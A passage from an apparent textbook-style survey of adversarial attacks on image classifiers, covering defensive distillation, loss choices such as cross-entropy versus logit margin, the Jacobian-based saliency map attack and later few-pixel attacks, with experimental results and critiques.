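The defence looked very effective. On MNIST, the success rate of JSMA, the attack used to test it, fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$.

Carlini and Wagner traced much of this to rounding. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network must make them about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. The logits' mean L1 norm was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At temperature 1 the softmax no longer scales them down, so it saturates.

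Suppose every logit were multiplied by 100, so that the chicken picture's logits were 220, 100 and 30. The probability of "cat" would be about $10^{-52}$. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer would store 0 for "cat" and 1 for "chicken". The three weights in the input gradient (each class's probability, minus 1 for the true label) would then be exactly 0, so the whole gradient would be 0 too. The multiplication doesn't change the label of any image, so the same images would still be adversarial examples.

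In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy for a target label should avoid this problem. With "dog" as the target, the weights are 1 for chicken and −1 for dog. But a program that computes the softmax first and then takes the logarithm rounds the dog's probability to 0 and loses the information needed to compute these weights.

The logit margin bypasses the softmax. With it, all three of Carlini and Wagner's attacks (for L0, L2 and L∞) succeeded on every image, and raising the temperature from 1 to 100 did not change the average L2 perturbation size on MNIST. The L-BFGS attack also worked again with the logit margin, and they note that dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax would fix it too. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that defensive distillation had been the state-of-the-art defence less than a year earlier.

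With random targets, distillation raised the average L2 size of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say distillation adds almost no value, which understates the near doubling on CIFAR-10. Still, an L2 size of 0.60 corresponds to a typical change of less than 3 brightness levels out of 255.

FGSM fails on distilled networks because the gradient is zero. Dividing the logits by $T$ restores the gradient, but FGSM still fails. Carlini and Wagner write, "We are unable to explain this phenomenon". Curvature could be part of the reason, because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image.

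Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using its gradients. Adversarial images made on an ordinary network with $\kappa = 40$ fooled the distilled network almost every time. They recommend this as a test for any new defence, since it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

### Two ways that cross-entropy goes wrong

Networks can have saturated outputs without distillation. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 defence whose input gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective against it. When they divided the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, the same attack found far more adversarial examples.

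A case with only two classes isolates this numerical problem. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, attacked networks that decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper is filled in. They first allowed every pixel to change by any amount. An attacker can then turn any image into any other, so accuracy should be 0%. One network's accuracy stayed at 1.7% with cross-entropy, even after extensive tuning, but fell to 0% with the logit margin. For two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin moves towards the wrong label, so the same image is optimal for both losses. The difference must therefore come from how well the search could optimise each loss.

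With three or more classes, the two losses can also disagree about which image is best. Suppose an attacker can reach either of two images. In the first, both wrong logits are 0.5 below the correct one, so the classifier's label is still right. In the second, one wrong logit is 0.1 above the correct one and the other is 3 below it, so the label is wrong. The cross-entropy is 0.79 for the first image and 0.77 for the second, so even an attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly will pick the first and fail to change the label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which maximising the margin finds the adversarial example that maximising cross-entropy misses.

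The loss matters even to attacks that use no gradients. Square Attack changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that improve the loss. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports that its success rate on ResNet-50 was 98.7% with the margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy rate rose to 98.0% when the attack settled on one wrong label early in the search and aimed for it. This suggests that an untargeted attack with cross-entropy wastes effort by pushing towards several wrong labels at once, while one with the margin loss always pushes towards the strongest. But fixing a target also replaces a loss that is nearly flat around the original image with a steep one, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

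### Which loss to use

On average, the logit margin is a better loss than cross-entropy for attacking defended networks. Croce and Hein attacked 43 such networks under L∞ using PGD with momentum, and the average robust accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin. Under L2, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

The margin doesn't always win, though. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compared losses on 30 defended networks, using 100 steps of PGD for each. Cross-entropy beat the margin on 12 of the 30, including all five MNIST networks. Some of the robust accuracies were:

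| Defence | Dataset | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | CIFAR-10 | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| YOPO, a faster form of PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 46.05% | 47.02% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA, training for a large margin | CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
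| PGD training | MNIST | 93.06% | 93.19% | 93.07% | 90.85% |

The rescaled cross-entropy is Yu and colleagues' own loss. Before each step, it multiplies all the logits by $t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest, and then computes cross-entropy as usual. With two classes, the size of the resulting gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{t}{\Delta} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{t}}$$

The gradient vanishes if $t$ is large, because of the exponential, or close to 0, because of the first factor. The best value of $t$ is about 1.28. For a saturated network with a gap of 120, this value raises the weight on the gradient from about $10^{-52}$ to 0.002, which a computer can easily store. With more than two classes, the best $t$ depends on all the logits, so the attack recomputes it at every step.

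This loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 networks. Yu and colleagues conclude that rounding errors are the basic flaw in cross-entropy. That is convincing for the first row of the table, where accuracy drops by 39 points. It is less convincing for the typical gain of two or three points, because adversarially trained networks tend to be much less confident, so rounding should not erase their gradients. Rescaling also changes the gradient's direction by changing how much each wrong label contributes to it, and this could explain the smaller gains just as well. Against MMA training, none of the single losses came within seven points of AutoAttack.

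Researchers still publish defences that work against attacks using one loss but fail against another. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on images in which the pixels whose brightness times gradient was largest were partly replaced by random values. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 77.02% accuracy under an iterative attack that used cross-entropy, but 1.28% when the same attack used a rescaled logit margin, one of the losses in AutoAttack.

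Zhang and colleagues present the method as a test of their theory rather than a complete defence, and say it does not obfuscate gradients because the trained network receives unaltered images. But training alone can mask gradients, as it did in the networks trained on FGSM images, and a 76-point gap in accuracy between two losses is strong evidence that it did so here. An extra penalty on the logits raised accuracy under the margin attack to 43.29%, which they call close to the 42.27% of an adversarially trained network. The same penalty lowered accuracy under cross-entropy to 36.92%, and an attacker can use whichever loss works better.

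## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label by changing as few pixels as possible, usually turning each one fully white or fully black. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack usually change most of an image by small amounts. Papernot and colleagues introduced JSMA in 2015. They thought that changing few features would also help attackers with inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than pictures.

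"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" explains the idea behind the attack with a tiny network that had learned the logical AND. The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, and its output should be 1 only if both round to 1. For the inputs (1, 0.37) the output is 0.11, and for (1, 0.43) it is 0.95, although 0.43 also rounds to 0 and the right answer is 0 in both cases. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input is large only in a narrow band around these values. An attacker who can compute the derivatives therefore knows which inputs are worth changing.

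### The algorithm

The attacker has an image, a target label $t$, the network's weights and a limit on the number of pixels. The main version of the attack brightens pixels:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Use it to score every available pair of pixels by how much brightening both would favour the target over the other classes.
3. Turn both pixels of the best pair white.
4. Remove these pixels from the search, because they can't get any brighter.
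5. Run the network on the new image. Stop if the label is $t$, if the attack has reached its limit or if no usable pixels remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

The limit is a percentage of the image's pixels, which Papernot and colleagues set to 14.5% for MNIST. That is 113.68 of the 784 pixels. Each round changes two pixels, so the attack can run for at most $\lfloor 113.68 / 2 \rfloor = 56$ rounds and change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29%.

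Because the search is greedy, a pixel that the attack has turned white stays white even if later changes make it unnecessary. The final count is therefore an upper bound on the number of pixels needed. Unlike the few-pixel solution of the linearised problem, JSMA recomputes the derivatives after every change. But its saliency score doesn't account for how much brighter a pixel can become, so the attack can choose a light grey pixel over a black one that would raise the target class's score more. This matters little on MNIST, where most pixels are black.

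The attack can also change pixels by less than the full range. Papernot and colleagues used full steps because smaller ones increased the number of pixels changed. Wiyatno and Xu (2018) measured this trade-off for a variant of the attack in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*. With full steps, the variant changed an average of 14.9 pixels per MNIST image, and the perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a maximum change of 0.5 per pixel, it changed 31.5 pixels, but the L2 norm fell to 1.71.

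### Scoring a pixel

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences a classifier's output. Researchers first used such maps to visualise what networks respond to, and Papernot and colleagues adapted them to show an attacker which pixels to change. The score of pixel $i$ depends on two quantities from the Jacobian:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

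As the pixel brightens, the target's logit changes at the rate $a_i$, and the sum of all the other logits changes at the rate $b_i$. The score is

$$S(x,t)_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i \, |b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition $a_i < 0$ excludes pixels that would lower the target's logit, and $b_i > 0$ excludes pixels that would raise the sum of the other logits. A pixel that passes the second test can still raise one of the other logits if the rest fall by more in total.

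Multiplying the two rates favours pixels that both raise the target and lower the other classes. A pixel with rates of 10 and −0.1 scores only 1, while a pixel with rates of 2 and −2 scores 4. A pixel that has only one of these effects scores zero, so a high score requires both, although Papernot and colleagues say that either is enough.

To attack by darkening pixels, the attacker reverses the two conditions. A pixel then qualifies if darkening it raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of the other logits.

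### Why the attack changes two pixels at a time

Few single pixels pass both tests, so JSMA adds up the rates of two pixels and applies the tests to the sums. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

| | Rate for the target | Total rate for the other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Alone, pixel 1 fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and pixel 2 fails because it lowers the target. Together they pass, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

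The example also shows a flaw in the tests. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. With ten classes, pixel 1 raises the target's logit at a rate of 5 and the other nine at an average rate of 0.01, so the target gains 4.99 on its average competitor. Pixel 2 lowers the target's logit at a rate of 0.5 and the others at an average rate of 0.67, so the target gains only 0.17. Pixel 1 accounts for nearly all of the pair's combined gain, yet it fails the test on its own. Pairing makes pixel 1 eligible again but requires changing a second pixel, although in a real image the attack might find a more useful partner than pixel 2.

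An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million groups of three. Papernot and colleagues considered using groups larger than pairs but decided against it because of the extra computation.

### Logits or probabilities

The published formulas use the network's output probabilities, but Papernot and colleagues used the logits in their implementation. They explain that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which carry less information about how the network responds to each pixel. For three sample digits, their network gave the correct class a probability of 0.99 and every other class less than $10^{-6}$. The derivative of a probability is proportional to the probability itself, so it is close to zero at every pixel for a target class this unlikely. They report better results with logits but give no figures.

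Probabilities would also simplify the score. Because they add up to 1, any rise in the target's probability equals the fall in the total for the other classes, so $b_i = -a_i$. Both tests then exclude the same pixels, and the score is just $a_i^2$. The best pair is the two pixels with the largest positive $a_i$, so the attack doesn't need to search through pairs. The cross-entropy for the target is $-\ln F(x)_t$, and its derivative is $-a_i / F(x)_t$. Ranking pixels by score is therefore the same as ranking them by the input gradient of the target's loss.

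Carlini and Wagner call the two versions JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (probabilities). Wiyatno and Xu compared them on MNIST, using the easiest target for each image and no pixel limit. They tested a network distilled at temperature 1, which gives no protection, and one defensively distilled at temperature 100:

| Network | Version | Success | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | Probabilities | 100% | 17.9 |
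| Temperature 1 | Logits | 100% | 52.0 |
| Temperature 100 | Probabilities | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| Temperature 100 | Logits | 100% | 37.1 |

On the distilled network, the probabilities are saturated and only the logits are useful, which supports Papernot and colleagues' concern about extreme derivatives. On the undefended network, the result is the opposite of theirs, because the logit version changed almost three times as many pixels as the probability version.

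A likely reason is that the logit version counts all the competing classes equally. Take the earlier chicken picture, with probabilities of 0.689 for chicken, 0.208 for cat and 0.103 for dog, and let "dog" be the target. Compare two pixels:

| | Rate for dog | Rate for chicken | Rate for cat | Logit score | Rate of $\ln F(x)_{\text{dog}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.59 |
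| Pixel B | 1 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 1.04 |

The logit version ranks pixel B higher because it lowers the cat logit, even though cat is not the strongest competitor and pixel B does not narrow the gap between dog and chicken. The probability version gives the most weight to the strongest competitor, so it ranks pixel A higher.

### The forward derivative and backpropagation

Papernot and colleagues call their approach "much more powerful than gradient descent techniques" used in earlier attacks. They distinguish the forward derivative from the gradients used in training because it differentiates the network's outputs rather than a loss, and with respect to the pixels rather than the weights. They therefore compute it forwards, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the pixels to the outputs. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats the contrast between JSMA and gradient-based methods.

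The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the L-BFGS attack and FGSM also differentiate with respect to the pixels. The forward and backward calculations give the same result, since the chain rule combines the same derivatives in both. With backpropagation, the whole Jacobian of an MNIST classifier takes ten backward passes, one per class. The forward calculation has to carry derivatives for 784 pixels through every layer, which is usually more work when a network has many more inputs than outputs.

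JSMA doesn't need the whole Jacobian, because one backward pass from the target's logit gives every $a_i$ and another from the sum of the other logits gives every $b_i$. Carlini and Wagner describe the attack in terms of ordinary gradients of the logits. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes this step as computing the model's Jacobian.

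The Jacobian contains more information than the gradient of a single loss, but JSMA reduces it to two numbers per pixel. Papernot and colleagues also say that their approach works for networks trained without labels. Backpropagation can work for these networks too, as long as the attacker can express the goal as a differentiable function of the output.

Their experiments don't test the claim, because they include no earlier attack on the same network for comparison. JSMA changes far fewer pixels than earlier attacks, which weren't designed to keep that number low. The new contribution was the greedy search for a few influential pixels, which works equally well with derivatives from backpropagation.

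### Experiments on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a network based on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 500 units, and ten outputs, and it labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

The first experiment applied the attack to ten images, one of each digit, to turn each into the other nine digits, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded. The easiest required changing 2 pixels and the hardest 108.

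The main experiment used 30,000 images and all nine wrong labels for each, which makes 270,000 attempts. With the limit of 14.5%, the attack reached the chosen label 97.10% of the time. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, and each attempt took less than a second. A smaller experiment tried darkening:

| Change | Source of the images | Attempts | Success | Average share of pixels changed when successful |
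|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening | Training set | 90,000 | 97.05% | 4.03% |
| Brightening | Validation set | 90,000 | 97.19% | 4.01% |
| Brightening | Test set | 90,000 | 97.05% | 4.03% |
| Darkening | MNIST | 9,000 | 64.7% | 3.62% |

The attack worked as well on images from the training set as on new ones, so it doesn't depend on the image being new to the network.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening works less well because it removes information the network needs to classify the image. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves few pixels to darken. But darkening always succeeded in Wiyatno and Xu's test of the probability version on the undefended network, and it changed 16.9 pixels on average, slightly fewer than brightening. That test used only the easiest target for each image, so it avoided the labels that are hardest to reach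 by erasing parts of a digit.

Papernot and colleagues also added 18,000 adversarial images generated by the attack to the training set, trained a new network and attacked it 9,000 times. The success rate fell by only 7.2%, but the attack changed 37.5% more pixels on average, which would raise the average from about 32 to about 43.

### Which digits are hard to attack

The attack's success depended on both the original digit and the target. The digits 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. For pairs with low success rates, the attack also tended to change more pixels when it succeeded.

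Papernot and colleagues tracked the probabilities during the attacks and found that the hard pairs needed more changes before the image lost its original label. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of changes for all pairs. They linked this to the network being more confident about some digits than others.

That could explain why some digits are hard to start from. It doesn't explain why 1 and 7 are hard to reach, because the network's initial confidence in an 8 is the same whatever the target. Those targets are probably hard to reach because this version of the attack can only add white pixels, so it can't erase the loops of an 8 to turn it into a 1.

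Neither the success rate nor the average number of pixels describes a pair of digits fully, since both depend on the pixel limit. Papernot and colleagues therefore combined them in a measure they call hardness. For an original digit $s$ and a target $t$, it is

$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the success rate and $\varepsilon(s,t,\tau)$ here means the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. They ran the attack with nine limits between 0.3% and 38.3% of the pixels and estimated the area under the resulting curve. If the success rate for a pair rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 1 as the average change rises from 1% to 2% and then to 4%, the estimate is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%.

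This measure can understate the hardness of pairs for which the attack seldom succeeds. If the success rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 while the average change rises from 3% to 5%, the hardness is 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%. The pair is much harder to attack than the previous one but gets a lower score, because the curve covers a smaller range of success rates. This may have mattered little on MNIST, where the highest limits allowed the attack to change hundreds of pixels.

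Hardness also requires thousands of attacks. To predict it without running any, Papernot and colleagues defined the adversarial distance between an image and a target label:

$$A(x,t) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pixels with } S(x,t)_i > 0}{n}$$

If 78 of 784 pixels have a positive score, the distance is 0.90. A distance close to 1 means hardly any pixels are useful to the attacker, so the image should be hard to attack. In practice, they counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances formed a pattern similar to that of the hardness scores, but the comparison was visual, with no reported correlation.

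They also proposed measuring the whole network's robustness by the smallest distance over a large set of images and targets. This is risky because the distance depends on how many pixels are useful, not on how useful they are. Making every derivative ten times larger would not change it. A network whose derivatives were all zero would get the highest possible distance of 1, so gradient masking would look like perfect robustness.

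Researchers are still looking for ways to predict which images are easy to attack. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, describe a 2025 measure called ZGP, the share of entries in the input gradient that are close to zero, which resembles adversarial distance. Both measures need a trained network. Liang and colleagues' own measure, object texture intensity, needs only the image and an outline of the main object:

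$$\text{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \left\| m \odot (f * x) \right\|_1$$

Here $f * x$ is the image after an edge-detecting filter, and the mask $m$ sets everything outside the object to zero. The measure is therefore low for small objects and for objects with faint texture, which Liang and colleagues found easier to attack. They used the measure to pick the most attackable 10% of 50,000 ImageNet images. In untargeted transfer attacks with an L∞ budget of 10/255, the average success rate on these images was 13.39% higher than on a random sample. For targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, the gain was 6.79%.

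These attacks change many pixels slightly, so the results may not carry over to JSMA. The measure fits Papernot and colleagues' findings on which digits are hard to start from, since an 8 has more edges than a 1. But it doesn't depend on the target, so it can't explain why an 8 is easier to turn into a 9 than into a 1.

### Do people still read the digit?

A successful JSMA attack may turn 32 pixels from black to white, a change with an L2 norm of up to 5.7. That is twice the distance between Goodfellow's images of a 4 and a 9, so it isn't obvious that the image still shows the original digit. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on an entirely black image, it produced recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5.

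They therefore recruited 349 people through the online service Mechanical Turk and asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. The results were:

| Images | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | Not stated | 71% |

A separate test varied how much the attack changed each pixel. With changes of up to 0.7 in either direction, people read the digits about as well as in the originals. With full changes, accuracy fell to about 90%. The three groups had 74, 184 and 203 members, or 461 in total, which is more than the study's 349 participants, so some people may have taken part more than once.

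The threshold of 14.29% equals the attack's limit of 112 pixels, so nearly all the successful images in the main experiment fall below it. People misread about 10% of the altered images in that range, compared with about 5% of the originals. The attack's 97.10% success rate is based only on the network's label, so the share of attempts that fooled the network while people still read the original digit must be somewhat lower.

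Papernot and colleagues conclude that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but their study didn't test this. They asked participants to name the digit, not to say whether the image looked altered. White dots on a black background are easy to see, and *L_p-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes the large changes made by L0 attacks as visible to the naked eye. The experiment by Sen and colleagues showed that a change isn't invisible just because it affects few pixels, and JSMA normally changes each pixel it selects as strongly as possible. A program can also find the changes easily. Papernot and colleagues noticed that the total squared difference between neighbouring pixels was always larger in their adversarial images than in the originals.

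Later accounts have overstated the results further. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes images above the threshold as unrecognisable, although people read 71% of them correctly. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) converts the threshold into 146 pixels for CIFAR-10, but the original JSMA study used only handwritten digits.

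A later study supports the finding that people can still read JSMA's images. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran the attack on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD. It fooled the network on 68 of 75 images and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. Participants read 97% of these digits correctly and 95% of the unaltered ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

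The same study shows that changing few pixels doesn't guarantee that people can still read the digit. One member of the team edited the 75 images by hand so that both people and the network would misread them. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels, slightly fewer than JSMA did, but participants gave the original digit only 3% of the time. JSMA's images stay readable because of which pixels the attack happens to change.

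In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) automated this kind of edit. For each of 100 digits, their program found the most similar training image of another digit, shifted or rotated it to fit, and copied over some of the pixels that differed. In 55 cases, at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new digit. These edits changed 25.9 pixels on average, fewer than JSMA's 32. On the images that people read as a new digit, an ordinary network's label matched theirs 80% of the time, but the label from a network designed to resist few-pixel attacks matched only 38% of the time, because it was often still the old digit.

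## The limits of JSMA and later few-pixel attacks

JSMA works well on small images, but it scales badly to large ones and often changes more pixels than it needs to. Later sparse attacks choose pixels differently, and the best of them can fool most ImageNet classifiers on nearly every image by changing 50 of its 50,176 pixels.

### The cost of searching pairs

In every round, JSMA scores every pair of available pixels. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs. JSMA treats each of the 268,203 colour values in an Inception v3 input as a separate pixel, which gives about 36 billion pairs, or about $2^{36}$ if both orders are counted. This is about 117,000 times as many pairs as in an MNIST image, for an input with 342 times as many values.

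For this reason, Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet, even after making an existing implementation 50 times faster, so they recorded it as failing on every image. When they dropped the pair search, JSMA succeeded far less often.

This problem should affect only the logit version, since the probability version can find the best pair by sorting the pixels. The problem is also less serious than it was in 2016, because a current graphics processor performs trillions of operations per second and could score 36 billion pairs quickly.

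### Distilled networks

Defensive distillation stops the probability version of JSMA by saturating the softmax. The logit version avoids the softmax, but Carlini and Wagner report that it fails too, and they think this is because it treats all competing classes equally. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack skips the pixel, even though the least likely class has no real chance of becoming the label. They argue that distillation makes this worse by enlarging the logits.

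The first part of the explanation describes a real flaw, but the second part is doubtful. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both of JSMA's rates by 100 and every score by 10,000, so the attack picks the same pixels. Distillation would have to change the logits in a less uniform way to cause the failure.

Wiyatno and Xu got the opposite result. In their tests, the logit version fooled distilled networks on all three datasets, with success rates between 95.6% and 100%. Both studies counted an attack as successful regardless of how many pixels it changed, so a pixel limit can't explain the disagreement.

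### Maximal JSMA

An attacker using JSMA must choose a target label and decide in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA removes both choices. In each round, it scores brightening and darkening every pair of pixels for every class. A change scores highly if it raises a wrong class's output and lowers the others, or if it lowers the correct class's output and raises the others. The attack makes the highest-scoring change and stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image.

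Suppose brightening a pair of pixels lowers the "cat" logit at a rate of 3 and raises the other logits at a total rate of 4. For the target "cat", the brightening form of JSMA scores this pair zero. Maximal JSMA scores it 12 and darkens both pixels.

The table shows the average number of values each attack changed on undefended networks, using probabilities and full steps. Every attack succeeded on every image. For the two JSMA rows, Wiyatno and Xu used the easiest target for each image.

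| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, brightening | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| JSMA, darkening | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| Maximal JSMA | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

On Fashion-MNIST, choosing the right direction matters a lot, and Maximal JSMA gets nearly the best result without being told which to use. But the extra freedom reduced the number of changes only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Maximal JSMA changed more values than JSMA with brightening, possibly because it is still greedy. The best change in one round may favour "cat" and the best in the next "dog", so the changes don't all push towards the same label.

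Maximal JSMA did better on the distilled MNIST network, where its logit version changed 14.7 pixels on average, compared with 37.1 for JSMA with brightening. It does not reduce the computation needed for large images, because it repeats the pair search for every class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

### Why gradient descent cannot count pixels

An attacker can't replace JSMA's scoring rules by adding the number of changed pixels to the objective and minimising it by gradient descent, because the count is flat almost everywhere. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't affect the count, which falls only when the change reaches exactly zero. The derivative is therefore zero or undefined, and gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

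The set of allowed images isn't convex either. With a limit of one pixel, one allowed image might change only the first pixel and another only the second, but the image halfway between them changes both. The attacker also can't try every combination, since a CIFAR-10 image has about $5 \times 10^{41}$ different sets of 20 pixels. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, note that finding the smallest number of changes that works is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently, so practical attacks use approximations.

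### Starting from every pixel

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction from JSMA. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them, while the L0 attack starts with permission to change every pixel and removes those it can do without:

1. Run the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still allowed.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributed, by multiplying its change by the gradient of the attack's loss.
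3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and fix it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last image that worked.

Each run of the L2 attack starts from the previous solution, which saves a lot of time because removing one pixel seldom changes the solution much. When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient in step 2 and simply removed the pixel with the smallest change, the attack ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels.

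The attack can adjust all the remaining pixels together after each removal, and by any amount. JSMA fixes each pixel's value when it selects the pixel. The table gives the average number of pixels changed:

| Attack | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
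| JSMA, probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |

Every attack always succeeded, except JSMA with logits, which reached the hardest MNIST target 98% of the time. With random targets, JSMA needed fewer changes on MNIST when it used probabilities, and fewer on CIFAR-10 when it used logits.

On ImageNet, the L0 attack succeeded on every image. It changed an average of 48 pixels to produce any wrong label, 410 to produce a randomly chosen label and 5,200 to produce the least likely label. These are 0.05%, 0.5% and 5.8% of the 89,401 pixels in an Inception v3 input. Carlini and Wagner describe the attack as the first published one to reach chosen labels on ImageNet by changing few pixels. It was two to ten times slower than their improved JSMA on the smaller images, and slower still on ImageNet.

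Distillation hardly affected it. With random targets, the average rose from 16 to 19 pixels on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

The L0 attack still can't restore a pixel once it has removed it from the set it can change, so it may miss a smaller set that includes that pixel.

### L1 penalties and SparseFool

Another approach replaces the number of changed pixels with the L1 norm, the total amount of change. Unlike the pixel count, the L1 norm has a gradient that an optimiser can follow. It also pushes small changes all the way to zero, which the L2 norm does not do.

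Suppose changing one pixel lowers the attack's loss at a constant rate of 0.5, and changing another lowers it at a rate of 0.08. With a penalty of $\delta^2$ on each pixel, the best changes are 0.25 and 0.04, so both pixels change. Adding an L1 penalty of $0.1|\delta|$ reduces the best changes to 0.2 and 0. The second pixel stays the same because changing it would add more to the L1 penalty than it would take off the loss. The elastic-net attack (EAD) combines L1 and L2 penalties in this way.

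The L1 size of a perturbation is still a poor substitute for a count of the values changed. A common L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, which allows an attacker to change 12 colour values from minimum to maximum, or all 3,072 values by about one brightness level each. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) points out that an L1 limit therefore doesn't guarantee a sparse perturbation. EAD changed a median of 460 values when Cinà and colleagues ran it on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18.

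SparseFool treats the decision boundary as flat, as DeepFool does, but measures the change to the image by its L1 size. It estimates the boundary, then changes the value that brings the image closest to that boundary, as far as the pixel range allows, and moves on to the next value if necessary. It then estimates the boundary again from the new image.

According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), SparseFool was 4.7 times faster on MNIST than JSMA, which searches pairs of pixels, and its perturbations were 2.9 times sparser. On ImageNet, it changed an average of 0.21% of the pixels, or about 105 in a 224×224 image, and took 7 seconds per image.

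SparseFool does much worse on networks trained to resist attacks. Cinà and colleagues tested it on two such MNIST networks, where it changed a median of more than 460 of the 784 pixels.

### Keeping only k pixels

An attacker who can change at most $k$ pixels can adapt PGD by keeping only the $k$ largest changes after each gradient step and setting the rest to zero. This attack, called PGD₀, often gets stuck. Suppose $k$ is 2, two pixels have changed by 1.0 and 0.9, and a third, unchanged pixel has a strong gradient. If a step changes the third pixel by 0.25, the attack resets that change to zero, so small changes can't build up over several steps. The third pixel can replace one of the others only if a single step makes its change one of the two largest.

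Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD avoids this by separating the choice of pixels from their values:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

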